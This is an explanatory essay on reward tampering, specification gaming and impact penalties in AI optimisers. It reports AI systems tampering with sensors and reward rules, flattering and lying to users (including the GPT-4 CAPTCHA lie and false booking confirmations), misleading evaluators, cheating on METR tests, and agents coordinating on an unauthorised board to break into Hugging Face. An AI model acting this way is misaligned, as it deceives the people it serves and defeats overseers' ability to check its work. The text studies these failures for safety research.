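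These results concern what certain agents prefer, and Ring and Orseau support them with informal arguments as well as proofs. Because using the box takes no effort, the results don't show what an agent would do if tampering took effort or might fail. They also depend on what the agent values. Hibbard proposed an agent that values the state of the world, as represented by its internal model, rather than its inputs. According to *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, this avoids the problem but requires an accurate model. For example, an agent that mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot itself while trying to dry its hair.

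### Two causal paths to a reward

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, use diagrams of cause and effect to work out when an agent could gain by tampering. Applied to the flat, such a diagram contains two paths:

- action → temperature of the flat → reading → reward
- action → relation between temperature and reading → reading → reward

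Running the boiler changes the temperature of the flat, while holding a lighter under the thermometer changes how the reading depends on that temperature. Both produce the same reading and the same reward.

Everitt and colleagues say that an agent has an *instrumental goal* to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event increases its reward. If a causal diagram has no path from the agent's action through the event to the reward, the agent has no such goal. The diagram can rule out a reason to tamper, but it can't prove that one exists, because an arrow means only that one thing may affect another.

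In one example from Everitt and colleagues, an agent is meant to push diamonds into a goal area, and its reward depends on how many diamonds its camera shows there. The agent can fix little pictures of diamonds to the lens, and it gets the highest reward by filling its view with them and then going to the goal area. The camera still correctly shows whatever is in front of it, so Everitt and colleagues define tampering by the relation between the reading and the facts that matter to the task. They add that an agent that needs the camera to find its way has some reason to keep the lens clear. That reason disappears if the agent sees through one camera and a different one determines its reward.

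An agent might also change the rule that turns readings into reward. In another example, the rule at first rewards rocks by mistake, and a user will correct it if the agent passes by. An agent that maximises all the reward it will receive changes the rule to reward both rocks and diamonds, then collects both.

Everitt and colleagues consider an alternative in which the agent judges future events by its current rule. If it also considers that a new rule would change its later behaviour, it avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. If it ignores that effect, it has no reason to avoid the user or alter the rule, and ends up collecting diamonds as intended. This last result assumes that the rule affects the world only through the agent's actions, and that the reward for an event depends only on the state of the world.

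So even among agents that pursue reward, the design determines whether an agent has an incentive to tamper. The analysis assumes that the agent learns while acting in the world where its reward originates, and that it chooses actions to maximise some form of reward.

### Reward as a message

In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022), Cohen, Hutter and Osborne consider an agent that has to learn its goal from its observations. People might send it a large reward because a flat is warm. The agent may conclude that sending the reward itself satisfied them, and no observation can refute this. It then has an incentive to take control of the reward.

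The agent can test this idea, and doing so may be worthwhile even if it thinks the test will probably fail. Suppose the agent gets a reward of 0.9 a day by heating the flat. It sees a 10% chance that its reward depends on the thermometer's reading rather than the room's temperature. Warming the bead would give it a reward of 1 a day if so, and nothing otherwise. A one-day trial therefore lowers its expected reward for that day by 0.8. If the agent has 1,000 days left, the chance of a better reward on the remaining days adds about 10 to its expected total, so the trial is worthwhile.

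For this to happen, the agent has to think of the idea, plan far enough ahead and be able to reach the thermometer. An expected penalty of more than about 9 would deter it. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* reports a much stronger conclusion by Cohen and colleagues, which also depends on assumptions. They concluded that a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would outcompete people for resources such as energy.

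### The guarded diamond

People who judge an AI by what they can observe face a similar ambiguity. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research organisation, imagines an AI that operates a vault containing a diamond. The owner sees the diamond through a camera and approves plans whose predicted video shows it in place. One plan keeps a thief out, while another lets the thief take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the lens. The camera works properly in both cases, and the owner approves both.

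To predict the video, the AI may need to work out what happens to the diamond, so the owner could train it to answer questions about that. But the owner can correct its answers only in cases they can judge. In those cases, an AI that reports the truth gives the same answers as one that reports what the owner would conclude from the video, so the training can't ensure that the owner gets the truthful AI.

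A fake diamond has to pass only the tests that its owner thinks of and can afford. It must differ from a real diamond in some way, but the difference may appear only under elaborate imaging, so even a persistent owner may never notice it.

### From the highest score to the agent's choice

An agent may not tamper with a measurement even if tampering would earn it the highest score. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), AI alignment researcher Alex Turner argues that reward during training strengthens whatever computations in the agent led to it. An agent that earns reward by heating flats becomes more inclined to heat flats. This process doesn't require the agent to want reward. If the agent has never touched the thermometer, training has not strengthened any tendency to do so. The agent might know that heating the thermometer with a lighter would increase its reward and still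 have no interest in doing it, just as many people know that a drug would give them pleasure and don't take it.

Turner and Baker (2022), in *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs*, distinguish training an agent with a judge from making the judge's verdict the agent's goal. They imagine a mother who wants her child to work hard, and compare a child who values hard work with one who cares only about how highly she would rate his plans. At first, the two would behave alike. But the mother has a crush on the gym teacher and unconsciously gives higher ratings to plans that involve being near the teacher, so the child who wants high ratings starts to spend time there. A far more intelligent version of this child might find a strange scribble that makes his model of her rating output 10 million instead of 8 or 9, whereas the child who values hard work has no reason to look for one.

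The argument applies even if the judge is only a formula inside the agent, with no device to tamper with. The danger grows with the number of plans the agent considers. If one plan in a million triggers a huge error, a child who considers five plans will almost certainly not come across one, but a search through ten million almost certainly will.

One reply is that some optimisers have no learned goals for training to shape. The Outcome Pump and the programmer who reruns a language model both select on the report alone, so they can select a false success even if no part of the system aims for one. A company that trains many agents and keeps the one with the highest score will also favour any agent that tampers without being caught.

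An agent may also discover tampering by accident. If it tries the lighter once in 10,000 attempts and makes a million attempts in training, it will do so about 100 times. On Turner's own account, the resulting rewards would strengthen the habit. Everitt and colleagues cite a 1954 experiment in which rats could stimulate their brains' pleasure centre by pressing a button, and quickly became addicted to it. As Turner's account predicts, a rat would not have craved the stimulation before it first pressed the button, but this did not stop it from becoming addicted afterwards. Everitt and colleagues add that an agent may not need advanced causal reasoning to exploit a route, since agents can often do something well before they understand how it works.

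The argument by Cohen and colleagues also implies that the reward can't show whether training has produced an agent that wants a warm flat or one that wants a high reading, because both earn the same reward as long as nobody tampers. The mother in Turner and Baker's parable has the same problem, because her two possible children behave alike at first. The parable gives a good reason to prefer the child who values hard work, but it gives her no way to be sure that she has him.

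If tampering scores highest, an optimiser will therefore tamper, provided it selects directly on the score, can find a way to tamper and loses little by doing so. Whether a trained agent will tamper depends on what training has produced. The evidence on this is in *Check what trained AI systems have done*.

### A person as a sensor

The inspector is also a sensor, because light from the thermometer's display reaches the inspector's eyes, the brain turns it into a judgement, and the inspector records that judgement as a tick on a form. In the experiments described earlier, faint changes to a picture moved such judgements only slightly. The picture in the vault doesn't have to be faint, because the owner sees it clearly but is wrong about what it means.

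A person can also introduce an error that the machines then record accurately. In Belgium's elections of 9 June 2024, at least 2,171 voters received the wrong electronic ballot documents, according to The Brussels Times' *'Not ruled out' that errors in electronic voting impacted Belgian election results*. Several minors, who could legally vote only for the European Parliament, said they had also been able to vote in the federal and regional elections. Two matching counters would not have revealed this, because both would have counted the votes that should not have been cast.

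Unlike the thermometer, the inspector can look for other evidence, for example by touching a radiator or asking the tenants. To deceive the inspector, an optimiser may then have to falsify several things at once. It could also leave the evidence alone and try to change the inspector's mood or loyalties. Everitt and colleagues mention a hypothesis that social media algorithms already influence users' emotions to obtain more "likes". If the algorithm's task is to show people useful posts, users' clicks are the measurement, and changing users' moods can increase them without making the posts more useful.

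## Check what trained AI systems have done

Recommender systems, such as social media algorithms, choose which posts or videos a person sees. Krueger and others (2020) coined the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for what happens when a system's own actions change the data it later receives, for example by changing what its users like. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and others, 2024) cites two later papers, by Carroll and others (2022) and by Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), as showing experimentally that recommenders can acquire incentives to influence users in harmful ways. Both papers used simulated users, so they are better evidence of what behaviour training can produce than of how easily real people's tastes change.

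Other trained systems have also reached their target through a judge or a user instead of doing the task, but the reason this was easy has varied. The judge may have high gain, meaning that a small change in its input produces a large change in its output. It may be badly guarded, for example because it can't see what the system did. Or it may approve of the wrong thing, so the system only has to supply that thing. Only high gain supports the claim about sensitive brains and sensors.

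### Approval from susceptible users

Williams and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that already had safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Other language models played the users. After each round of conversations, the researchers adjusted the model to make approved replies more likely and disapproved ones less likely. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, although nobody had instructed the model to manipulate anyone. Better-rated replies arose only through random variation in what it wrote.

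In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs or steal, and the model learned to encourage them because they gave it a thumbs-up when it did. The users were the judges, and they judged wrongly because they already wanted the wrong thing. In another setting, users asked the chatbot to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed. Users disliked hearing about the failure, so the model learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. These judges were badly guarded against deception because they couldn't see the tool.

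In a third setting, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who tried it enjoyed it and gave better ratings afterwards, so the model learned to leave out the drawbacks. Here the model did raise its ratings by influencing a person's decision, but Williams and colleagues concede that the setting was unrealistic.

At first, every simulated user would reward harmful replies. The researchers then repeated the therapy experiment with only 2% of users doing so. The model still learned to encourage those users, while giving the others appropriate advice. It told them apart by descriptions of their character, and gave opposite replies in two conversations that differed only in that description. The result also held when the descriptions didn't call the susceptible users gullible. So the model could find the few users who were easily influenced, which is the hard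 part of exploiting a decision boundary, although it had a written clue about every user.

Targeting susceptible users barely changes the average rating. Suppose susceptible users approve of 90% of harmful replies and 30% of honest ones, while everyone else approves of 10% of harmful replies and 80% of honest ones. If 2% of users are susceptible, a model that gives everyone honest replies earns 79.0% approval, and one that gives everyone harmful replies earns 11.6%. A model that gives harmful replies only to the susceptible users and honest ones to the rest earns 80.2%, so a developer who looked at the average would see a slight improvement.

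Standard tests didn't reveal the problem either. After training in which 2% of users were susceptible, the model scored the same as before on tests of toxicity and *sycophancy*, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Adding safety examples, even when they made up 75% of the training data, improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harm. The researchers had another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking setting, this stopped the lies about successful bookings, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead.

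Williams and colleagues found the same pattern in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. These are all 2024 models, much weaker than current ones, and the users were simulated. The researchers argue that the pattern would appear with real users even if only a small minority resembled the simulated ones.

### What real users rewarded

Within six months OpenAI had a related problem with real users. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT. OpenAI's first account of the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

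OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how an update made its model more sycophantic. The company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal in training, along with other changes. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

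Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly "off", but the company went by the users' response. The user trial was a poor check on the training because both depended on what users liked. OpenAI also had no release test for sycophancy.

The judge's error made this route easy to take, and the weaker main signal did less to block it. OpenAI published no rates, and because it changed several things at once, readers can't tell from its account how much the thumbs ratings contributed. The episode confirms that something like the simulated problem can occur in a real product, but it is not evidence that GPT-4o singled out susceptible users.

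### Approval without correctness

People who are paid to judge correctness might be harder to mislead than users who rate what they like. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with real evaluators. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually trains a *reward model* to predict people's ratings, then trains a language model to get high predicted ratings.

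Wen and colleagues compared human evaluators' verdicts on a language model's output with the correct answers, before and after RLHF. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes each to decide which answer was right. In the other task, the model wrote programs, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each one. A program earned its reward by passing the two easiest tests, which stood in for human judgement.

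| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers approved before RLHF | Wrong answers approved after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model trained on general preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, reward model trained for this task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The evaluators spent as much time as before on the reading task and slightly more on the programs, so they had not become lazier. After RLHF, the model's arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. Its wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test an evaluator wrote. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness itself, the model became more accurate, and its wrong answers misled people far less often.

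*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a 2026 re-examination in ICLR Blogposts, disputes what caused this. It found that the original study's code cut the passages so short that about 86–88% of training examples no longer contained enough information to determine the answer. The language model could therefore rarely work out the right answer. The reward model did not receive the passage, so it could only assess whether an argument sounded plausible.

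A repeat of one of the reading experiments used the full text, a newer language model and a prompt that let the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the model showed no sign of gaming the reward. A second repeat cut the passages again but kept the newer model. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. So the missing text explains most of the difference in accuracy, but the change of model or prompt also mattered.

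The re-examination covers only one of the three experiments and involved no human evaluators. According to the re-examination, Wen and colleagues defended the limited information as part of a realistic evaluation, though their paper doesn't mention it. In the programming task, the code cut about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the answers, which may have encouraged dense programs. The evaluators in the original study did approve more wrong answers after the model was trained, but it is unclear whether ordinary RLHF would have this effect when the model has a fair chance of being right.

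### Getting a person to act

In these experiments people mostly acted as judges, but *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) retells a case in which a person carried out part of the task. During a 2023 safety evaluation, GPT-4 needed to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out automated programs. It asked a worker on an odd-jobs website to solve it. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

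A researcher suggested hiring a worker and relayed the messages, but GPT-4 came up with the lie. One false sentence had a large effect, much as a telephone call does on a trained fireman. GPT-4 couldn't reliably solve the puzzle by itself, so the honest alternative was to admit it was an AI and hope the worker would still help. Nobody measured how often such an excuse works.

### Robots, circuits and games

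Dharna and colleagues collected 26 anecdotes, 16 of them newly documented by the researchers involved. They chose cases that had surprised people, so the collection can't be used to estimate how often such cases occur. It is more useful for understanding why a measurement failed.

Researchers trained a robot to grasp objects by having a person watch pairs of short video clips and pick the one that looked closer to success. The robot learned to hold its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The single camera didn't show depth, and the problem went away once the researchers added visual cues for depth.

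A program learning to play the dungeon game *NetHack* had to find a character called the Oracle several levels down. Instead, it stayed on the first level and ate a mould that causes hallucinations, which make every monster keep changing its appearance at random. When a monster next to the player happened to look like the Oracle, the detector recorded a success. It recorded successes in 40% of games, which no earlier method had managed. These resemble the Outcome Pump's false acceptances, except that the program first found a way to make them common. Earlier algorithms had trained in the same game without finding the trick, perhaps because they explored the game less thoroughly.

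Language models can mislead one another in simple ways. In a system for producing varied programming puzzles, one model wrote the puzzles and another labelled the skills they required. The writer began adding comments that claimed skills its puzzles didn't need, and the labeller copied the claims. Hiding the comments from the labeller solved this. In another project, an automated search looked for prompts that made a language model give unsafe replies, and a classifier scored the results. The search also found text so unusual that the classifier mistook safe replies for unsafe ones. This may be a case of high gain, like the altered pictures that fool neural networks, but Dharna and colleagues don't report how small a change was enough to fool the classifier.

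The clearest case of high gain comes from a 2002 experiment in which Bird and Layzell let an evolutionary algorithm connect transistors in real hardware to produce a steady signal at 25,000 cycles per second. They deliberately left out capacitors, which normally set the frequency of such a circuit, and this made a real oscillator harder to build. Some of the resulting circuits instead used tracks on the circuit board as an aerial and amplified faint radio signals from nearby computers. The scoring program sampled the output for only two milliseconds, or about 50 cycles. The signal looked steady for that long, but an oscilloscope showed its frequency changing rapidly. Using radio signals to meet the target therefore depended on both strong amplification and a short measurement.

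### Programming agents and their scorers

More recent cases involve far more capable systems. In June 2026 METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, tried to measure the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. METR (2026) reported that its detected rate of cheating was higher than that of any public model it had tested with the same agent software. (OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post.)

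METR normally counts an attempt as a failure if the model breaks the rules or exploits a loophole. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that this method gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, while counting the same attempts as successes gave more than 270 hours. Leaving out the cheating attempts gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, according to R&D World. METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement.

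Excluding the cheating attempts removed the data for several of the longest tasks. This fits the idea that a model cheats when honest work is hard, but the longest tasks may also have had more loopholes. Telling these explanations apart would require comparing long and short tasks with the same loophole.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that the hack lasted several days and that the agents coordinated it on an unauthorised message board.

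Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes in a summary that about 1,200 agents in separate computing environments used the board. The agents found a general way to cheat on the test within four hours, then spent days trying to trick the scorer into accepting it. Weak guarding made this possible, since the agents could communicate despite their separation. But the route took a lot of effort. It could still have saved work overall if one trick worked on every task and all the agents shared it. Alternatively, the agents may not have been minimising effort.

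Learning to exploit a scorer can also affect a model's behaviour outside the task. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a model that had learned to exploit the scorer on programming tasks also behaved worse in unrelated tests. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) similarly reports that misbehaviour in other tests rose when models began exploiting the scorer during training, and didn't rise in runs where they never did. The runs without exploitation weren't a randomly chosen control group, so some other difference between the runs might have contributed. However, models whose training prompts presented the exploit as acceptable behaved about as well elsewhere as models that had never learned it. Using specially written documents to teach models beforehand that the exploit was acceptable didn't prevent the misbehaviour, even though the models came to express that idea.

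| Case | What it rewarded or tested | Comparison | Result | Why the route was cheap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues | Simulated users' ratings | Before training; less susceptible users | Harmful replies aimed at 2% of users | Judge's error; weak guarding in the booking task |
| GPT-4o update | Users' ratings, among other signals | Previous version | More sycophancy, no rates | Judge's error; weaker guarding |
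| Wen and colleagues | Predicted approval, or two easy tests | Before RLHF; reward for correctness | 18 to 24 points more wrong answers approved | Judge's error |
| Grasping robot | A person's choice between clips | None | No rate | Judge's error |
| *NetHack* | Oracle next to the player | Earlier algorithms | 40% recorded success | Detector's error |
| Evolved circuit | Steady signal for two milliseconds | None | Near-perfect score | High gain; scorer's error |
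| GPT-5.6 Sol | Completing programming tasks | Other public models | 11.3 or over 270 hours | Weak guarding |
| Attack on Hugging Face | Score on a hacking test | None | Days of work on the scorer | Weak guarding |

### What the honest route cost

The table supports the first two premises well, that targets leave the method open and that they can be reached in ways nobody considered. It gives much less support to the claim about sensitivity. In most of these cases, the system gave the judge something the judge already tended to accept, using ordinary means such as agreement, a false statement or a misleading view, rather than finding a delicate push.

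The cases also provide little evidence about whether the optimiser took the easier route, because hardly anyone measured how much work honest success would have taken. Honest therapy replies were easy to write, but susceptible users didn't reward them. In the booking setting the tool failed, so honest effort couldn't have produced a ticket. These experiments show what training does when honesty receives less reward, not when it takes more work.

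A closer example comes from the building game *Minecraft*. OpenAI researchers trained agents on videos of people playing, then rewarded them for making a series of items. A glitch let an agent make an item appear without crafting it, and the reward program counted the useless copy. An agent trained on a broad collection of videos exploited the glitch and never made the tools that required a real item. An agent trained only on the first few minutes of play, when people repeatedly craft basic items, did not have this problem. Dharna and colleagues report that the researchers thought this agent was already good enough at real crafting to reach the later, larger rewards.

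The re-examination of the reading experiment suggests the same thing, since accuracy rose once the model could work out the answer. But restoring the text also helped the judge, so it made honest work easier and deception harder at the same time. All of these accounts also leave out systems that cheated without being caught, and most of the systems that could have cheated but didn't.

### An experiment that would find the switch

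A direct test would vary the difficulty of the honest task and the judge's error rate separately. Suppose a language model writes programs, and thorough hidden tests establish which are correct. A weaker judge decides which programs earn the reward. The experimenters plant a flaw in the judge so that it sometimes accepts wrong programs that contain a certain harmless feature.

Before any training, the researchers measure how often the model writes a correct program and how often it writes a wrong one that the judge accepts. A simple selector, which reruns the model until the judge accepts a program, should behave like the Outcome Pump. The table shows the predicted share of accepted programs that are correct.

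| Correct programs | 0.1% wrong but accepted | 1% wrong but accepted | 10% wrong but accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99% | 91% | 50% |
| 1% | 91% | 50% | 9% |
| 0.1% | 50% | 9% | 1% |

The selector switches gradually and reaches the halfway point where the two rates are equal. An agent that maximises reward should switch abruptly, at a different point, because it matters to the agent only how reliably the feature works, not how often it turns up by chance.

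For example, suppose the untrained model writes a correct program 5% of the time and could reach 40% with practice. Once in 1,000 attempts, it writes a wrong program that contains the feature, and the judge accepts such programs 90% of the time. About 98% of the selector's accepted programs are then correct. A maximiser that knows of the flaw uses it every time, because 90% is better than 40%. Training that strengthens whatever earned reward starts with about 56 honest successes for every false one, so it might settle into honest work, as the *Minecraft* agent did. It might also gradually move to the flaw. Which of these happens is the most interesting result to look for, because Turner argues that reward doesn't automatically become an agent's goal.

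Some runs should use a judge that errs at random. The model can't exploit random errors, so training shouldn't make wrong programs more likely to pass. If the share of wrong programs this judge accepts stays level while the share the flawed judge accepts climbs, the model has learned to use the flaw and isn't just benefiting from a judge that makes mistakes.

To test whether the amount of work matters in itself, the experimenters would keep both success rates fixed and vary how much work it takes to exploit the flaw, from one added line to a long series of steps, with a small penalty for each step. Suppose success earns a reward of 1. Honest work succeeds 40% of the time and incurs a total penalty of 0.1, so it is worth 0.3 on average. Exploiting the flaw succeeds 60% of the time, so it is worth 0.55 if the total penalty is 0.05, but only 0.25 if it is 0.35. A maximiser should therefore go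 back to honest work once the penalty for exploiting the flaw exceeds 0.3. A system whose behaviour didn't change as the penalty rose would be a counterexample to the third premise, that optimisers select routes that take little work more often than routes that take a lot.

Researchers could run the reading task with human judges and harmless questions. The model would get either the full passage or a cut one, and the judge would get either the full passage or none, making four combinations. The most informative combination would give the model the full passage and the judge none, because the model could then find the right answer but could also argue for a false one without the judge being able to check. In the re-examination, one training run with full passages took about three days on eight graphics processors. Three runs of each combination would take about five weeks on the same hardware,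 and the judges would also have to be paid.

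## Limit how hard and how far the optimiser pushes

A penalty on each step, as in the experiment proposed above, favours tampering when the judge's flaw takes only one line to exploit. This matters for proposals to restrain an optimiser without listing every route it mustn't take. Most of them penalise the optimiser for its actions or for the changes it makes, while others limit how thoroughly it searches for the best action.

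### Penalties on effort

Suppose an agent scores 1 for heating the cold flat with the boiler and 0.8 for warming the thermometer's bead, a method that sometimes fails. The boiler uses 600 kilojoules and warming the bead takes 0.1 joules. Without a penalty on energy use, the agent runs the boiler. A penalty of 0.001 per kilojoule lowers the boiler's value to 0.4 and leaves the bead's almost unchanged, so the agent warms the bead. At 0.002 per kilojoule, running the boiler is worse than doing nothing. The penalty would have to reach 8,000 per kilojoule to stop the agent warming the bead, which would also stop it doing any useful heating.

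Counting actions instead of joules doesn't help much, because a lie to the inspector is a single action. The least-effort formula also implies this, since by that formula an unstable system is thousands of times easier to move than a stable one. A penalty on effort is useful when the harm itself takes effort, just as weak motors keep a robot from breaking down a door.

A designer can look for this failure by raising the penalty and checking the flats with a second thermometer that the agent can't reach. If the number of recorded passes stays level while the number of warm flats falls, the penalty is pushing the agent towards the sensor.

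### A small push with a large side effect

A penalty on effort need not reduce side effects, though people may also favour it because they expect a gentle agent to disturb little else. In the earlier model of an unstable variable x, suppose x drives both the target, which equals c₁x, and a bystander, which equals c₂x. To move the target by D, the optimiser has to move x by D/c₁, and this moves the bystander by (c₂/c₁)D, regardless of the size of the push.

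For example, let x be how alarmed a town is. Each unit of alarm brings two more off-duty firemen to the station and puts 40 more cars on the roads. To bring in six more firemen, an optimiser must raise x by three units, which also puts 120 more cars in the fire engine's way. This might take a week of posters in a calm town or a single rumour in a nervous one, but the added traffic is the same.

An optimiser could repair the damage with a second push, but a penalty on effort discourages that too. Suppose the growth rate is 1, c₁ is 1 and c₂ is 3. Moving the target by 1 in five units of time takes an effort of 0.00009 and moves the bystander by 3. If the bystander then moves only while it is being pushed, returning it in the same time takes an effort of 1.8, about 20,000 times as much.

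The side effect is small only when c₂/c₁ is small. Warming a thermometer's bead affects hardly anything except the reading, but changing a person's belief may influence many decisions.

### Comparing the world with and without the agent

An *impact measure* is a number meant to say how much an action changes the world compared with default behaviour. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, give an AI the utility

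U = u − μR,

where u rewards the task, R measures the AI's impact, and μ sets how heavily impact counts. They put an upper limit on u, so that the AI can't justify an enormous impact with an even larger score.

To define R, let X be the event that the AI is switched on and ¬X the event that it never is. The designers choose a huge number of varied facts about the world, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. Each combination v of their values has one probability with the AI and another without it. The impact is the largest difference between the two:

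R = max over v of |P(v | X) − P(v | ¬X)|.

In the cold flat, suppose the only variable is whether the room is warm. As before, a faulty timer runs the boiler on one day in a hundred. An AI that runs the boiler every day raises the probability of a warm room from 0.01 to 1, so R is 0.99. An AI that warms the bead leaves the room as it was, so R is 0. Like the penalty on effort, this one favours the false reading, because real success changes more of the world.

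Armstrong and Levinstein warn that there may be no safe setting of μ between those at which the AI does nothing and those at which it acts dangerously. Designers who start with μ very high and lower it until the AI acts might see nothing happen for a million reductions, and the next one might produce a dangerous action. In the flat, with scores of 1 and 0.8 as before, the AI warms the bead at every setting of μ above about 0.2.

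Armstrong and Levinstein also suggest a remedy. Suppose an AI gives stock-market advice, and its owners will announce that the advice was good if they become ten times richer within a year. Under the remedy, the penalty compares only worlds in which the owners make that announcement. The AI may make the announcement more likely, but the world must otherwise resemble one in which the owners got rich without the AI.

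We can do the same for the flat by comparing only days when the thermometer reads 20 °C. Without the AI, the timer causes about a hundred times as many of these readings as a stuck thermometer does, so the room is warm on 99% of those days.

| Route | Impact R | Impact R, given a reading of 20 °C |
|---|---|---|
| Running the boiler | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Warming the bead | 0 | 0.98 |

The comparison now detects the false reading, but only because honest successes usually cause that reading by default. The base-rate objection relied on this too. If most landlords already cheated, the same penalty would favour cheating.

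The AI estimates the penalty R itself, so nobody has to measure the room. But the estimate is still a measurement, and an AI that can modify itself might tamper with it by changing the part that makes the estimate or how it processes the inputs. Armstrong and Levinstein list this as an unsolved problem.

Another of their proposals exempts the content of the AI's messages from the penalty, so that the AI can be useful. The proposal blocks other kinds of influence, but they accept that the messages themselves may be very dangerous. Because of the exemption, the penalty does not discourage the AI from reaching its target by influencing a reader's brain through its messages.

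To check whether the penalty is failing in the flat, someone could compare the passes with the gas bill. A run of passes with no rise in gas use suggests that the AI is avoiding impact by avoiding the task.

### The butterfly problem

An impact measure depends on how finely it describes the world. Anything an AI does or fails to do leaves particles in slightly different places, and the differences spread. If the measure counts every detail, a whispered word and an explosion both change almost everything, so the penalty can't distinguish them. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, used earlier to compare distributions of histories, also fails here. It is infinite because a world in which the AI is on is impossible if the AI is off.

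Armstrong and Levinstein group worlds into coarse categories to avoid this problem. They use a very close election to illustrate how the measure should work. An AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter, who eats apricots instead of biscuits and votes for Alice instead of Bob, and Alice wins as a result. Armstrong and Levinstein don't think this should count as a high impact, because all sorts of minor events could have swung the election.

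Their formula gives the same answer if the AI couldn't foresee the effect. If Alice's chance of winning was 50% with or without the AI's breakfast, R for that variable is 0, whoever wins. But if the AI knew that apricots would raise her chance to 90%, R is 0.4. So R can be above 0 for a decision that the AI steered and still be 0 for one that it merely disturbed.

It can do this only if the altered decision affects one of the chosen variables. Suppose the AI flatters an inspector until he would pass any flat it manages, but the flat he inspects that day is warm anyway. The room, the reading and the verdict are the same as they would have been without the flattery. The change in his mind makes no difference until the next inspection, which may come after the last date that the variables cover.

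The designers could add variables about people's opinions, but this version of R becomes less sensitive as the list grows. Suppose the only variable is whether a fireman sets out early. The default probability is 50% and the AI makes it certain, so R is 0.5. Now add 19 variables that behave like unrelated coin tosses. There are about a million possible combinations, and the AI changes the probability of each by only about one in a million. R falls to about one in a million, although the AI has done the same thing to the fireman. Adding up the differences over all combinations and halving the total gives 0.5 in both cases. Armstrong and Levinstein say that other versions of the formula could work.

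Designers can test whether an impact measure is too coarse by deliberately making a change it should detect. If they win over an inspector themselves and the calculated impact doesn't change, the measure will also fail to detect an AI doing the same. *Low impact agency* (2023), a review of this research, calls limiting an AI's impact promising but finds many open problems even in defining low impact.

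### Keeping other states within reach

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, measure impact by what an agent can no longer bring about. Let reach(x, y) be 1 if the agent is already in state y, 0 if it can't get there from x, and smaller the more steps it needs. If s is the current state and s′ is the state that would have resulted from doing nothing, the penalty is

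average over all states y of max(reach(s′, y) − reach(s, y), 0).

Suppose a robot can stand in either of two places near two vases. Each vase is whole or broken, so there are eight states. If we ignore how many steps it takes to reach a state, the robot can reach all eight while both vases are whole. After breaking one vase it can reach only four, so the penalty is 0.5, and after breaking both it can reach only two, so the penalty is 0.75. A cruder measure depends only on whether the robot can get back to the original state. It gives the maximum penalty for the first broken vase, so the robot has no reason to spare the second.

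The choice of comparison matters as much as the formula. Krakovna and colleagues tested several versions in gridworlds, which are simulated worlds made of a few squares. When they compared the current state with the starting state, the agent took a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt before a hungry diner could eat it, because eating can't be undone. When they compared the current state with a world in which the agent had never acted, the agent in many versions rescued a vase from the belt, collected the reward and put the vase back to be smashed. To avoid both problems, they compared each action with doing nothing at that moment, then followed both forward to include delayed effects. An agent that obstructs other people or undoes its own work is therefore a sign that the comparison was badly chosen.

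Relative reachability penalises an altered decision mainly when the change is hard to reverse. Suppose a listener is either convinced or unconvinced, the agent can switch them either way in one step, and each step lowers reachability by 1%. The penalty for convincing the listener is then 0.005. It would be 0.5 if the agent could never change the listener back. Since reachability depends on the agent's abilities, an agent that is very good at changing people's minds may receive almost no penalty for doing so.

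The measure also tends to miss a false reading. The bead cools within minutes, but the boiler burns fuel that the agent may be unable to replace, so real heating can again incur the larger penalty.

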